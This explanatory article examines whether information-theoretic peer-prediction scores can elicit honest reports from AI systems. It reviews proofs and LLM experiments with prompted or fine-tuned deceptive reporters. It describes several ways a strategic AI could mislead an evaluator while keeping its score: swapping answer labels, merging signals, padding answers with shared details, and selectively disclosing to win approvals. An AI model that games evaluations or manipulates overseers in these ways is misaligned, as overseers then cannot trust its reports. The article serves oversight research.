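# When the data processing inequality fails to guarantee honest reports from strategic AI systems

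## What does the data processing inequality promise about honest reports?

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much information one quantity gives about another. It shows that processed data, such as a summary or a randomly scrambled copy of a document, is no more informative about anything else than the original was, as long as the processing draws on nothing but the original.

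The theorem matters for AI oversight because it suggests a way to score answers that nobody can check. Someone who asks an AI system to review a technical paper, for example, may have no answer key and too little expertise to judge the review. For such cases, *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) proposes that the evaluator (the person, model or procedure that does the scoring) ask whether two answers share information about the same source, rather than which answer is better. A reporter (the AI system or person whose answers are scored) then gets a higher score the more information its answer shares with that of a peer, another reporter who faced the same question. If distortion can only lower the score, a reporter who wants the highest score has no reason to distort.

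The argument is sound, but it applies more narrowly than it seems to. Its scope depends on what a reporter may do. Each reporter privately observes a signal about the question, such as a diner's impression of a restaurant or a model's reading of a document. An honest report states that signal. A garbling is any rule, possibly random, that turns the signal into a report without using further information. Garblings include honest reporting, which changes nothing, as well as lying on every third question and ignoring the signal altogether.

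### How much two answers share

Suppose that two reporters look at a long series of photographs and say of each whether it is violent. Each answers yes half the time, and the two agree on 80% of the photographs. Their joint distribution lists how often each pair of answers occurs:

| | Peer says yes | Peer says no |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter says yes | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reporter says no | 0.10 | 0.40 |

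The row and column totals, all 0.50 here, are the marginals, which show how often each reporter gives each answer regardless of what the other reports. If the two reporters answered independently, each pair of answers would occur with a frequency equal to the product of its marginals, 0.25. The actual frequencies are 0.15 higher where the answers match and 0.15 lower where they differ. These differences are the dependence between the reporters, and mutual information is the general name for a measure of their size. It is zero when the answers are independent.

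One such measure is TVD information, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps and is named after the total variation distance between the two tables. Four gaps of 0.15 add up to 0.60, so the TVD information is 0.30. For yes/no answers that agree at least as often as chance would produce, it equals the agreement rate minus the chance rate, which is one half when the answers are balanced. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two reporters each answer "yes" 55% of the time and agree 70% of the time. They would agree 50.5% of the time by chance, so their TVD information is 0.195.

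The older measure, Shannon's, is based on entropy (H), the smallest average number of binary digits needed to record an outcome. A balanced yes/no answer has an entropy of one bit. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines the mutual information between X and Y as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y. In the photograph example, somebody who has seen the peer's answer can guess the reporter's with 80% confidence. This leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so the two answers share 0.278 bits. For any balanced signal that passes through a symmetric error, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the mutual information as one bit minus the entropy of the error rate.

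### The inequality and its proof

Let Y be the peer's signal, X the reporter's own signal, and R the reporter's report. The three form a Markov chain, Y → X → R, when the report depends on the peer's signal only through the reporter's own. This means P(r | x, y) = P(r | x), so learning R gives no further information about Y to anyone who already knows X. The arrows don't have to represent causes. When two people view the same photograph, for example, the photograph causes both impressions, and neither impression causes the other.

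For any such chain, the data processing inequality states that

I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X).

The proof takes a few lines, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives it in full. It rests on the chain rule, by which the information that two variables jointly carry about a third splits into what one of them carries and what the other then adds. Apply the rule to X and R together, in both orders:

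I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;R|X)

I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X|R)

The last term of the first line is what the report adds about the peer's signal for somebody who already has the reporter's signal. In a Markov chain that is nothing. Setting the two lines equal leaves

I(Y;X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X|R),

and since information is never negative, I(Y;R) cannot exceed I(Y;X). The equation also gives the price of a distortion. The reporter loses exactly I(Y;X|R), the amount that the original signal could still tell about the peer's to a reader who had only the report.

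TVD information has no chain rule of this kind, but a direct argument works. A garbling takes the gaps in each row of the table and moves fixed shares of them into other rows. Where positive and negative gaps land in the same cell they partly cancel, and no move can make the total of the absolute gaps larger. Take a reporter that flips a random quarter of its answers. The yes–yes cell keeps three quarters of its own gap of +0.15 and receives a quarter of the −0.15 below it, which leaves +0.075. All four gaps halve in size. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, prove the same result for a whole family of measures, the f-mutual informations, which includes both Shannon's and this one. (They leave out the factor of one half, so the 0.30 of the example is 0.60 in their units.)

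Some garblings in the photograph example, each set against an honest peer, come out as follows:

| What the reporter does | Agreement | TVD information | Shannon information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its signal | 80% | 0.30 | 0.278 |
| Flips a random quarter of its answers | 65% | 0.15 | 0.066 |
| Turns a random half of its "no" answers into "yes" | 65% | 0.15 | 0.091 |
| Says yes to everything | 50% | 0 | 0 |

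Flipping a quarter of the answers halves the TVD score and cuts the Shannon score by about three quarters. The slanted reporter in the third row loses as much TVD information but less Shannon information, because a "no" from this reporter is as reliable as an honest reporter's. The same distortion can therefore lower the two scores by different proportions, but no distortion raises either score.

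### Paying for what two reports share

Peer prediction schemes reward people by comparing their reports with other people's, without using known answers. Economists and computer scientists developed them for restaurant ratings, image labelling and students' marking of each other's coursework. The simplest version pays for agreement. Two viewers who say yes to all the photographs always agree without looking, so they earn more than honest viewers, who agree on 80% of them. Shnayder and colleagues call such empty agreement a long-standing weakness of the field, since many schemes paid more for it than for honesty.

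Paying for agreement also discourages people from reporting minority views. A diner who had a bad meal at a popular restaurant expects the next reviewer to praise it, and so earns more by praising it too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser addressed this problem in the 2005 paper that introduced peer prediction. In their scheme, the evaluator knows the joint distribution of the signals, uses each report to forecast what the peer will say, and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. The payment formula is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected pay to a forecast that matches the forecaster's real beliefs. The unhappy diner therefore does best to report the bad meal, because the resulting forecast matches what the diner now believes, which is that praise is still likely but less likely than it seemed before the meal.

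Kong and Schoenebeck noticed that this kind of payment for honest reports is a payment for mutual information. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For the photographs, a forecaster without a report gives 50% to each answer and scores −1 bit every time. A forecaster with an honest report gives 80% to the matching answer and scores −0.722 bits on average. The improvement of 0.278 bits equals the Shannon mutual information between the two signals.

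They then generalised the idea as the Mutual Information Paradigm. Each reporter submits a signal, and the evaluator picks another reporter at random as the peer and pays the first the mutual information between their two reports. The evaluator can use any measure of mutual information that is symmetric, never negative, zero for independent reports, and subject to the data processing inequality. They proved that honesty then maximises each reporter's expected pay whatever strategies the others follow, a property called "dominantly truthful". Most earlier schemes guaranteed only that honesty is best for a reporter whose peers are also honest.

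The proof uses the inequality once. Let Q be the peer's report, which may be honest, careless or a lie. The reporter's own report R comes from its signal X and perhaps some private randomness, so for anyone who knows X, R adds nothing about Q. The chain is now Q → X → R, and the inequality gives

MI(R;Q) ≤ MI(X;Q).

The right-hand side is what the reporter would earn by stating X. The step holds however the peer produced Q. If the peer flips a random quarter of its answers, an honest reporter earns 0.15 in TVD information, and a reporter that also flips a random quarter of its own answers earns 0.075. If the peer says yes to everything, every strategy earns zero, including honesty. Honesty is therefore "optimal" in the sense that no other strategy earns more. For honesty to earn strictly more than the alternatives, the reporter has to believe that at least one other reporter is telling the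 truth, and the measure and the distribution of signals have to meet further requirements.

The same inequality also implies that a reporter who lies alone can never raise a partner's pay, because mutual information is symmetric. It limits the pay for partial work too. Kong and Schoenebeck show that, for the f-mutual informations, a reporter who does a given share of the work earns at most that share of the full pay. For example, looking at half the photographs and tossing a coin for the rest has the same statistical effect as flipping a random quarter of the answers. It earns exactly half the pay under TVD information (0.15 of 0.30) and less than a quarter under Shannon information. If looking takes effort, a reporter does best to look at everything or at nothing, depending on whether the full pay is worth the full effort. No payment of this kind gives a reporter a reason to work if all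 its peers are guessing.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a simple payment for yes/no questions that comes close to this ideal. It pays 1 when a reporter and a peer agree on the same question, and subtracts 1 when the reporter's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit. Honest viewers of the photographs earn 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average, while a pair who always say yes earn 1 − 1 = 0. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that when two honest reporters' signals agree more often than chance, their expected payment equals their TVD information.

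### Swapped labels

If a reporter answers no for every photograph it finds violent and yes for every other, its agreement with an honest peer falls from 80% to 20%. The gaps in the table change sign but not size. Both measures ignore the sign, so the reporter's score stays at 0.30 on one and 0.278 bits on the other, even though every report is false.

The inequality implies that any one-to-one relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, as MIT OpenCourseWare shows. Relabelling and undoing it are both forms of processing, so neither can raise the information, and the amounts before and after must be equal. The inequality therefore protects the information that a reader who knew the reporter's code could recover, but not the meaning of the report. A reporter that swaps "yes" and "no" can get a perfect score, yet it will mislead an evaluator who takes "yes" to mean yes.

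The literature calls such a rule a permutation strategy. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, gives the example of a person who says "like" for every dislike and "dislike" for every like. Theorems in the field consistently make an exception for permutation strategies, so honesty can earn strictly more only than strategies that are not permutations.

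A better payment formula can close part of the gap. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment keeps the sign of the dependence, so a lone swapper among honest reporters earns 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 and has good reason to stop. But if the peer swaps, the best reply is to swap too, so honesty is no longer the best reply to everything the peer might do. If everybody swaps, each reporter earns 0.30 again.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the reports alone cannot solve this last problem. No truthful mechanism that starts without knowledge of how signals are distributed can always pay honesty strictly more than relabelling. The proof for yes/no questions compares a world in which 30% of the signals are "yes" with a mirror world in which 70% are. If everybody swaps their answers in the first world, the evaluator receives the same reports as from honest people in the mirror world, and must pay the same. Likewise,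 swapping in the mirror world pays the same as honesty in the first. If honesty always earned strictly more than swapping, honesty in the first world would have to earn both more and less than honesty in the mirror world, which is impossible.

Kong and Schoenebeck still think the guarantee is strong, because relabelling seems unnatural and risky and saves no effort. Shnayder and colleagues add that it takes coordination and brings no benefit. These arguments are probably right for paid crowd workers. They are less reassuring when the payment ignores the sign of the dependence, because one reporter can then relabel without anyone's cooperation. Relabelling also brings no benefit only in terms of pay, so a reporter with another reason to mislead the evaluator can do it without losing any pay. Fixing this requires information from outside the reports. If the reporter applies the same rule throughout,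 a handful of questions with known answers will reveal how its labels correspond to the true ones.

Other changes besides relabelling can also leave the score intact. Suppose the reporter's "yes" signals come in two equally common grades, "certain", with which the peer agrees 95% of the time, and "leaning", with which the peer agrees 65% of the time. If the reporter says plain "yes" for both, the peer agrees 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. This merger lowers the score from 0.334 to 0.278 bits in Shannon information but leaves it at 0.30 in TVD information. Both grades make a "yes" from the peer more likely, so no gaps cancel when the reporter merges them. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof that every distortion short of relabelling strictly lowers the score requires a strictly convex measure, which Shannon information is and TVD information is not. It also requires every pair of signals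 to imply different probabilities for the peer's answer. When two signals imply the same probabilities, a reporter can hide the difference between them without lowering the score under either measure, however much that difference matters to the evaluator.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Honesty is the best policy in practice only if six conditions hold. The argument uses most of them at specific steps.

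1. The reporter cares only about the score. Shnayder and colleagues state this openly as an assumption: what a reporter gains rises in proportion to the payment and depends on the reports in no other way. Their example of what it excludes is a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send more business there. The inequality limits what such a reviewer can earn from the scheme, and has no bearing on what the extra business is worth.

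2. The reporter uses only its own signal. This is what made the term I(Y;R|X) vanish in the proof. Robertson and Koyejo accordingly confine their claim to strategies that rework the reporter's own signal. A reporter with side information, anything it knows beyond the signal it is asked for, may be able to make its report more informative about the peer's answer than the honest signal would be.

3. The reporters share no hidden clue. A garbling may use random numbers, but they have to be private. If reporters can all key their answers to the same irrelevant feature, such as the first letter of each question (an example that Kong mentions), they can agree without considering the question at all. Robertson and Koyejo warn that resistance to gaming and quality can come apart when reporters add shared but unhelpful overlap.

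4. The report does not affect what it is compared with. The inequality sets an honest and a distorted report against one and the same Q. When the peer reads the report before answering, or the evaluator changes the comparison in response to it, each possible report meets a different Q, and the inequality no longer ranks them.

5. The questions are fixed, and the reporter answers each by the same rule. A joint distribution is a tally over many questions, so it matters which questions go into the tally. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that the questions look alike in advance and that each reporter receives them in a separate random order. Shnayder and colleagues prove, for a broad class of payments, that a reporter who varies its rule from question to question then earns the same as one who applies the average of those rules throughout. A reporter that can tell the questions apart, or can influence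 which of them count, falls outside that result.

6. The payment equals the true information measure. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that their paradigm is not yet a mechanism, because computing the payment takes the full joint distribution and the evaluator sees only the reports. The working version for which they prove honesty dominant needs infinitely many questions. With fewer, the payment is an estimate, and a reporter may find ways to raise the estimate that leave the information where it was.

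## How well does it work for scoring language models?

The sixth condition becomes a problem when researchers apply this idea to text. The photograph example needed only a two-by-two table, but two summaries of the same article almost never use the same words, so nobody can tally how often each pair of texts occurs. Researchers therefore use a critic, a language model that estimates the information score by reading the reports. Critics have often done better than models that rate answers directly, but nearly all the evidence comes from distortions that the researchers chose in advance.

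### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo show the critic two reports and ask whether both come from the same source. Some pairs are real, meaning that both reports describe one document. Others are shuffled, with reports on two different documents. The critic's true positive rate is the share of real pairs that it labels as real, and its true negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs that it labels as shuffled. The estimate of TVD information is

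true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

A critic that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart scores about zero, and one that never makes a mistake scores 1.

In the photograph example, a real pair consists of two viewers' answers about one photograph, and a shuffled pair combines answers about different photographs. Suppose the critic calls a pair real whenever the answers match. It correctly labels 80% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, so its estimate is 0.80 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.30, which equals the TVD information calculated earlier. A worse critic, which calls a pair real only if both answers are yes, correctly labels 40% and 75%, so its estimate is 0.15. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives the general rule that, sampling error aside, no critic's estimate exceeds the TVD information, and the best possible critic's estimate equals it. An imperfect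 critic therefore undervalues reports. But it may undervalue some more than others, so a distorted report can still gain if the critic can more easily tell its real pairs from shuffled ones.

Robertson and Koyejo tried the method in ten domains: two sets of German–English translations, seven sets of summaries (of news, bills, medical papers, dialogues and Reddit stories), and reviews of 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. In each domain one model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote reports under 29 or 30 different instructions, which fall into four groups:

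- Faithful reporters did the task accurately.
- Style reporters changed the presentation, for example by writing a summary as poetry or in bureaucratic language.
- Strategic reporters distorted the content. Some changed facts, some hinted at conspiracies, and some described a paper's method as a different one.
- Low-effort reporters wrote something generic or very short.

The study counts the faithful and style groups as good faith and the other two as problematic. The researchers grouped the instructions by how they expected each one to affect the information, which is not quite the same as grouping them by honesty. For example, reviews that gloss over a paper's limitations with excessive enthusiasm count as good faith, while translations into words a child could understand count as problematic.

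The critic was also GPT-4o-mini, and it was not given the source document. It compared every reporter with every other in both orders, which makes 870 comparisons per document for 30 reporters. As a baseline, the same model judged which of two reports was better, in one version with the source document and in another without it.

The main measure was Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores of the good-faith and problematic groups divided by the spread of the scores. Robertson and Koyejo had set 0.5 as the threshold for success before they ran the study. The information score passed it in all ten domains, with values from 1.82 to 7.23. The judge with the source passed in nine. The judge without it passed in four by the paper's table, although the text says six, and in three domains it preferred the problematic reports. Five of the domains show the range:

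| Domain | Information score | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary translation | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
| Summaries of medical papers | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Summaries of Reddit stories | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| Very short news summaries | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| Peer review | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

When the evaluator cannot use the source, the relevant comparison is with the blind judge, which the information score beats easily. Its advantage over a judge that can read the source is less secure, since that judge did better in two of the ten domains. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the study with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the source did better in both domains they tried (4.74 against 1.85 for literary translation, and 9.68 against 6.71 for medical papers).

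These large effects also depend on averaging over many comparisons. Robertson and Koyejo tested single comparisons by measuring how often two faithful reports on a document scored higher as a pair than a faithful report and a problematic one on the same document, where chance would give 0.5. The information score scored between 0.70 and 0.77 in nine domains but only 0.54 in peer review. Over all ten domains it averaged 0.73, while the judge with the source averaged 0.66, even though the judge's figure pooled its verdicts over many comparisons. The method is therefore much better at ranking reporters over a long series of tasks than at catching one bad answer.

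### Shared information is not correctness

Peer review is the hardest of the ten domains and the closest to what an evaluator without expertise would need. Here are the average information scores of some types of review:

| Type of review | Information score |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.901 |
| Low effort | 0.894 |
| Experimental results subtly altered | 0.893 |
| Written by the human ICLR reviewers | 0.818 |
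| Method misdescribed | 0.758 |

A review that misreports a paper's results scores 99% as high as a faithful one, and higher than the reviews that human experts wrote. This is largely because the critic is instructed to look for details, facts, entities and themes that two unrelated texts would be unlikely to share. A review with altered results still names the right method, datasets and research question, so the critic can easily link it to other reviews of the paper. Misdescribing the method changes much more of the review's content and lowers the score more.

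The same kind of manipulation is easier to detect in short texts. News summaries with altered facts scored 0.371, compared with 0.702 for faithful ones, probably because names and numbers make up much of a short summary. Summaries that hinted at a conspiracy the article never mentioned lost much less, scoring 0.623, just below the 0.636 for summaries written by people.

A better critic would close only part of the gap, because information shared with a peer differs from correctness in principle. First, it is not the same as information about the task, since a reporter gets no credit for knowing something true that its peers don't know. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, points out that when two reporters' errors are independent, the data processing inequality makes the information they share a lower bound on what either knows about the task. Suppose the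 truth is a fair coin toss and each reporter misreads it 10% of the time. Each report then carries 0.53 bits about the toss, but the two reports disagree 18% of the time, so they share only 0.32 bits.

Second, as with swapped labels, a report can be false without losing any information. A reviewer who adds five percentage points to every accuracy figure would keep the full score even with a perfect critic. Robertson and Koyejo describe their score as a measure of information shared with peers, "not correctness", and recommend using it alongside judgement from people who know the field.

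Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness and a partial remedy in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, which compares several scoring methods on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They altered texts in two ways. Manipulations, such as polished rewriting, empty filler or more extreme opinions, are meant to raise the score without adding content. Degradations remove or corrupt content, for instance by deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict. A good score should not rise after a manipulation and should fall after a degradation.

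| Scoring method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations that failed to lower it (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| "Same source?" score for whole reports | 0 | 15 |
| The same score, claim by claim | 0 | 3 |
| Four language models as judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |

The first row is Robertson and Koyejo's method. It resisted every manipulation, but that alone proves little, because a score that never changed would do the same. The method also failed to detect many real losses. For example, in two of the three peer-review datasets, turning a favourable review into an unfavourable one did not significantly lower the score. The claim-by-claim version splits the reference text into single statements, has the critic check whether the report supports each one, and then subtracts the support that the report gives to statements from an unrelated text. This version resisted all the manipulations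 and still detected most of the degradations, so insensitivity cannot explain its success. The choice of model does not explain the difference between judge and critic either, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the manipulation tests as a judge and none as a critic.

The judges' one remaining advantage was their closer agreement with human ratings. Across the four datasets with such ratings, GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.26 to 0.63, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the claim-by-claim score and 0.04 to 0.29 for the whole-report score. A judge is therefore still the better choice for predicting which of several ordinary answers people would prefer. This advantage matters much less once reporters have a reason to tailor their reports to raise the score.

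### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, estimate Shannon information instead, and use it to train a model as well as to evaluate models. Their critic (they call it the expert) is a small language model that tries to predict one reporter's answer from another's. To score a reporter against one peer, the procedure runs as follows:

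1. The critic reads three earlier questions with the answers that the reporter and the peer gave, which show it how the two usually write.
2. It reads the new question and the reporter's answer. The procedure records the probability that the critic now gives to the peer's actual answer, word for word.
3. The procedure records the same probability again with all the reporter's answers left out.
4. The reporter earns the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

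The procedure sums these amounts over all peers, and over all critics if there are several. An answer that makes the peer's answer four times as probable scores two bits, and one that makes it less probable scores a negative amount. Each amount is the forecasting payment from the photograph example, with a language model as the forecaster, so its average equals the Shannon information if the critic's probabilities are right.

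Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, while someone who has not solved it can't predict the correct solution. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, in which no reporter can gain by departing from it alone, if all reporters and critics share the same expectations about how answers are distributed. A second theorem replaces this assumption with a large and varied pool of reporters and critics, and guarantees that the gain from lying is small. Both guarantees are weaker than dominant truthfulness, which holds whatever the peers do.

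For the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore it without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 across 85 subjects. SmolLM, a critic with only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training, scored the answers. The fine-tuned model then learned from 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher score. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters, about fifty times larger than the critic, recovered less.

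Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score withstands optimisation. The experiment does show that a very weak critic can supply a useful training signal, but it is a mild test of optimisation. Three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so the deceptive copy was always in the minority. The training was also offline, with the answers and their scores fixed beforehand, so the model could not try new kinds of answers and discover a dishonest one that scored well.

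### Weak critics and difficult subjects

The most surprising result is that critics' scores resisted deception better when the critic was smaller relative to the reporter. Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, using models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. They then measured how well scores from critics of 0.135 to 7 billion parameters distinguished the honest copies from the deceptive ones. The resistance held up when the reporter was more than 100 times the critic's size. Judges' ratings became less resistant as the judges became smaller relative to the reporters, and were worse than guesses against deceivers 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

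Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong critic can work out the likely answer on its own, so the reporter's text changes its prediction very little. A weak critic has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer greatly improves its prediction and a deceptive one makes it significantly worse, which widens the gap between the two answers' scores.

The pattern is too irregular for an evaluator to pick a critic by size alone. When the reporters were an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of the questions with a critic of 0.5 billion parameters, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion and 74% with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues advise testing candidate critics on a small set of tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but it means an evaluator still needs some known answers before trusting the method on tasks where the answers are unknown.

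Telling correct answers from incorrect ones is harder than telling honest copies from deceptive ones. With reporters of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was as follows:

| Parameters of critic or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
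| Judge's rating | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that even a good score tends to correlate only weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome. This explains small correlations but not negative ones. With the largest critic, correct answers scored lower on average than incorrect ones.

Averaging scores over a whole subject looks better, but the results vary greatly by subject. Qiu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as reporters and compared each model's mean score in a subject with its accuracy there. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

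They observe that the method does better on reasoning than on recall, and suspect that expectations about other people's answers differ less in scientific subjects. Another possible reason is that a correct derivation shows where a careless solver would go wrong, while knowing an obscure fact doesn't help predict which wrong fact a peer will offer. Whatever the cause, an evaluator cannot assume that a score that works in mathematics will also work in a subject where nobody has checked it.

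### Paying models to mark each other's answers

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty of comparing long texts. One model answers questions, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, mark every answer as correct or incorrect. The three markers are the reporters, and their reports are again yes/no answers, so the evaluator can compute their scores by counting, without a critic.

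The payment formula comes from Kong. For each pair of markers, the evaluator splits a batch of questions into two halves and makes a two-by-two table of the marks for each half. It then takes each table's determinant, which is the product of the two cells where the markers agree minus the product of the two where they disagree. For the frequencies in the photograph example, this is 0.40 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.15, exactly half the TVD information. The payment is the product of the two determinants, and on average it is proportional to the square of the true determinant. Four questions are enough for the theory to apply. Squaring removes the sign, so swapped labels don't reduce a marker's payment here either.

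The markers adjusted their judgements over ten rounds to earn more, and their majority vote decided the final answer. On MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, the vote was right 70.7% of the time, against 60.0% for the best alternative method. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, it was right 87.0% of the time, against 78.0%. Part of the gain came from weaker markers catching up with the strongest, which already scored 82.9% on the ARC questions and 62.7% on MMLU. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5% but stayed below the 25% that guessing would give.

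None of the markers in these benchmark tests were instructed to deceive, so the results show that the payment can help cooperative models pool their knowledge, but not how well it would work on a marker with other aims. The theory also assumes that the markers' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the models separately, but models run separately can still share errors from their training. One marker was the same model that wrote the answers, and another was built on a model from the same family.

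### Which conditions the experiments tested

The three projects concentrate on the sixth condition, whether an estimate can stand in for the true information measure. They mostly assume the other five or build them into the set-up:

| Condition | Robertson and Koyejo | Qiu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter cares only about the score | Assumed; reporters followed instructions | Built into the training, assumed elsewhere | Built in |
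| It uses only its own signal | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Reporters share no hidden clue | Assumed, apart from a test with altered text | Partly tested, with several deceivers at once | Assumed |
| The report does not affect what it is compared with | Built in | Built in | Built in within each round |
| The questions are fixed and the reporter applies one rule | Built in | Built in | Assumed |
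| The payment equals the true measure | Tested on prompted distortions | Tested on prompted and trained deception | Met on average if the other assumptions hold |

Even for the sixth condition, the tests covered a narrow kind of opponent. A reporter told to alter a paper's results did not see its score, and did not try a different alteration when the first one scored poorly. Qiu and colleagues came closer to a realistic case with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people because its training rewarded human approval. Weak critics also detected its deception, but its training had not rewarded it for fooling a critic that measures information.

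Robertson and Koyejo describe an attack they did not try, in which a reporter packs its answer with as many details from the source as possible, useful or not, to overlap more with whatever the peer says. They expect this could raise the score while making the answer worse for a human reader. Xu and colleagues, who also fixed their manipulations in advance, recommend that future tests include an adversary that searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information.

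## What can a reporter gain without violating the inequality?

The guarantee's first condition is that the reporter cares only about its score, but an AI system may also have a stake in what the evaluator does with the report. For example, if a developer rewards a coding model for every change that a reviewer accepts, the model benefits from acceptance whether or not the change is safe. Such a reporter can gain by choosing how much of what it knows to pass on, even without side information, hidden clues or a faulty critic. Every such choice is a garbling, so the data processing inequality still holds.

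### Persuading a rational evaluator

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a reporter can gain in this way from a rational evaluator who knows exactly what the reporter is doing. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who wants convictions chooses what to investigate. The same numbers apply to a reporter that reviews proposals.

Suppose 30% of proposals are safe, and the reporter can tell which ones but the evaluator can't. The evaluator wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, so it approves any proposal that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The reporter wants approvals and values each one equally. Its information policy is its rule for what to say in each state of the world, which here is whether a proposal is safe or unsafe.

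The reporter's best policy is to endorse every safe proposal and a random 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 proposals, it endorses the 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Each endorsed proposal then has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, so the evaluator approves all 60 and rejects the other 40, which are all unsafe.

| Reporter's policy | Approvals | Correct decisions | Information conveyed (bits) |
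|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Honest | 30% | 100% | 0.881 |
| Endorses safe proposals and 3/7 of unsafe ones | 60% | 70% | 0.281 |

The evaluator holds no false beliefs. It knows that half of the endorsed proposals are unsafe, but it can't do better than approve them. As a result, half of its approvals are wrong, and it decides correctly no more often than it would without a report.

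The bits in the last column come from the entropy formula. A proposal with a 30% chance of being safe leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty. An endorsement raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, and a refusal to endorse removes it. Endorsements occur 60% of the time, so the average uncertainty after the report is 0.6 bits, and the report conveys 0.281 bits.

The evaluator's beliefs after the report must average to its prior, the belief it started with, because an evaluator who expected the next report to raise its estimate would already have raised it. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint a rational evaluator imposes on the reporter, so for any set of beliefs with the right average, some reporting policy produces it.

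This makes it possible to read the best policy off a graph of the reporter's payoff against the evaluator's belief. In the example, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 from there on. By splitting the evaluator's belief between two points on the graph, the reporter can reach any payoff on the straight line between them. Its best payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the smallest concave function on or above the graph. (A concave function never curves upward.) Here that function rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at 50%, then stays flat, so the best payoff at the 30% prior is 0.6.

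The evaluator gains nothing because the reporter adds unsafe proposals to those it endorses until approval is only just worthwhile. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, apart from some special preferences, whenever an optimal policy leaves the evaluator uncertain, the evaluator is also indifferent between two actions. An evaluator that is indifferent between approving and rejecting every time it approves does no better than if it rejected everything.

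### The price of full disclosure

An information score can correct this if the reward is large enough. Suppose each approval is worth b to the reporter, and the evaluator gives the reporter a reward of w for each bit its reports convey about the true state. The reporter then earns an average of 0.3b + 0.881w per proposal by being honest and 0.6b + 0.281w by using the persuasive policy. Persuading gains it 0.3b but loses it 0.6w, so it earns at least as much by being honest when w is at least b/2.

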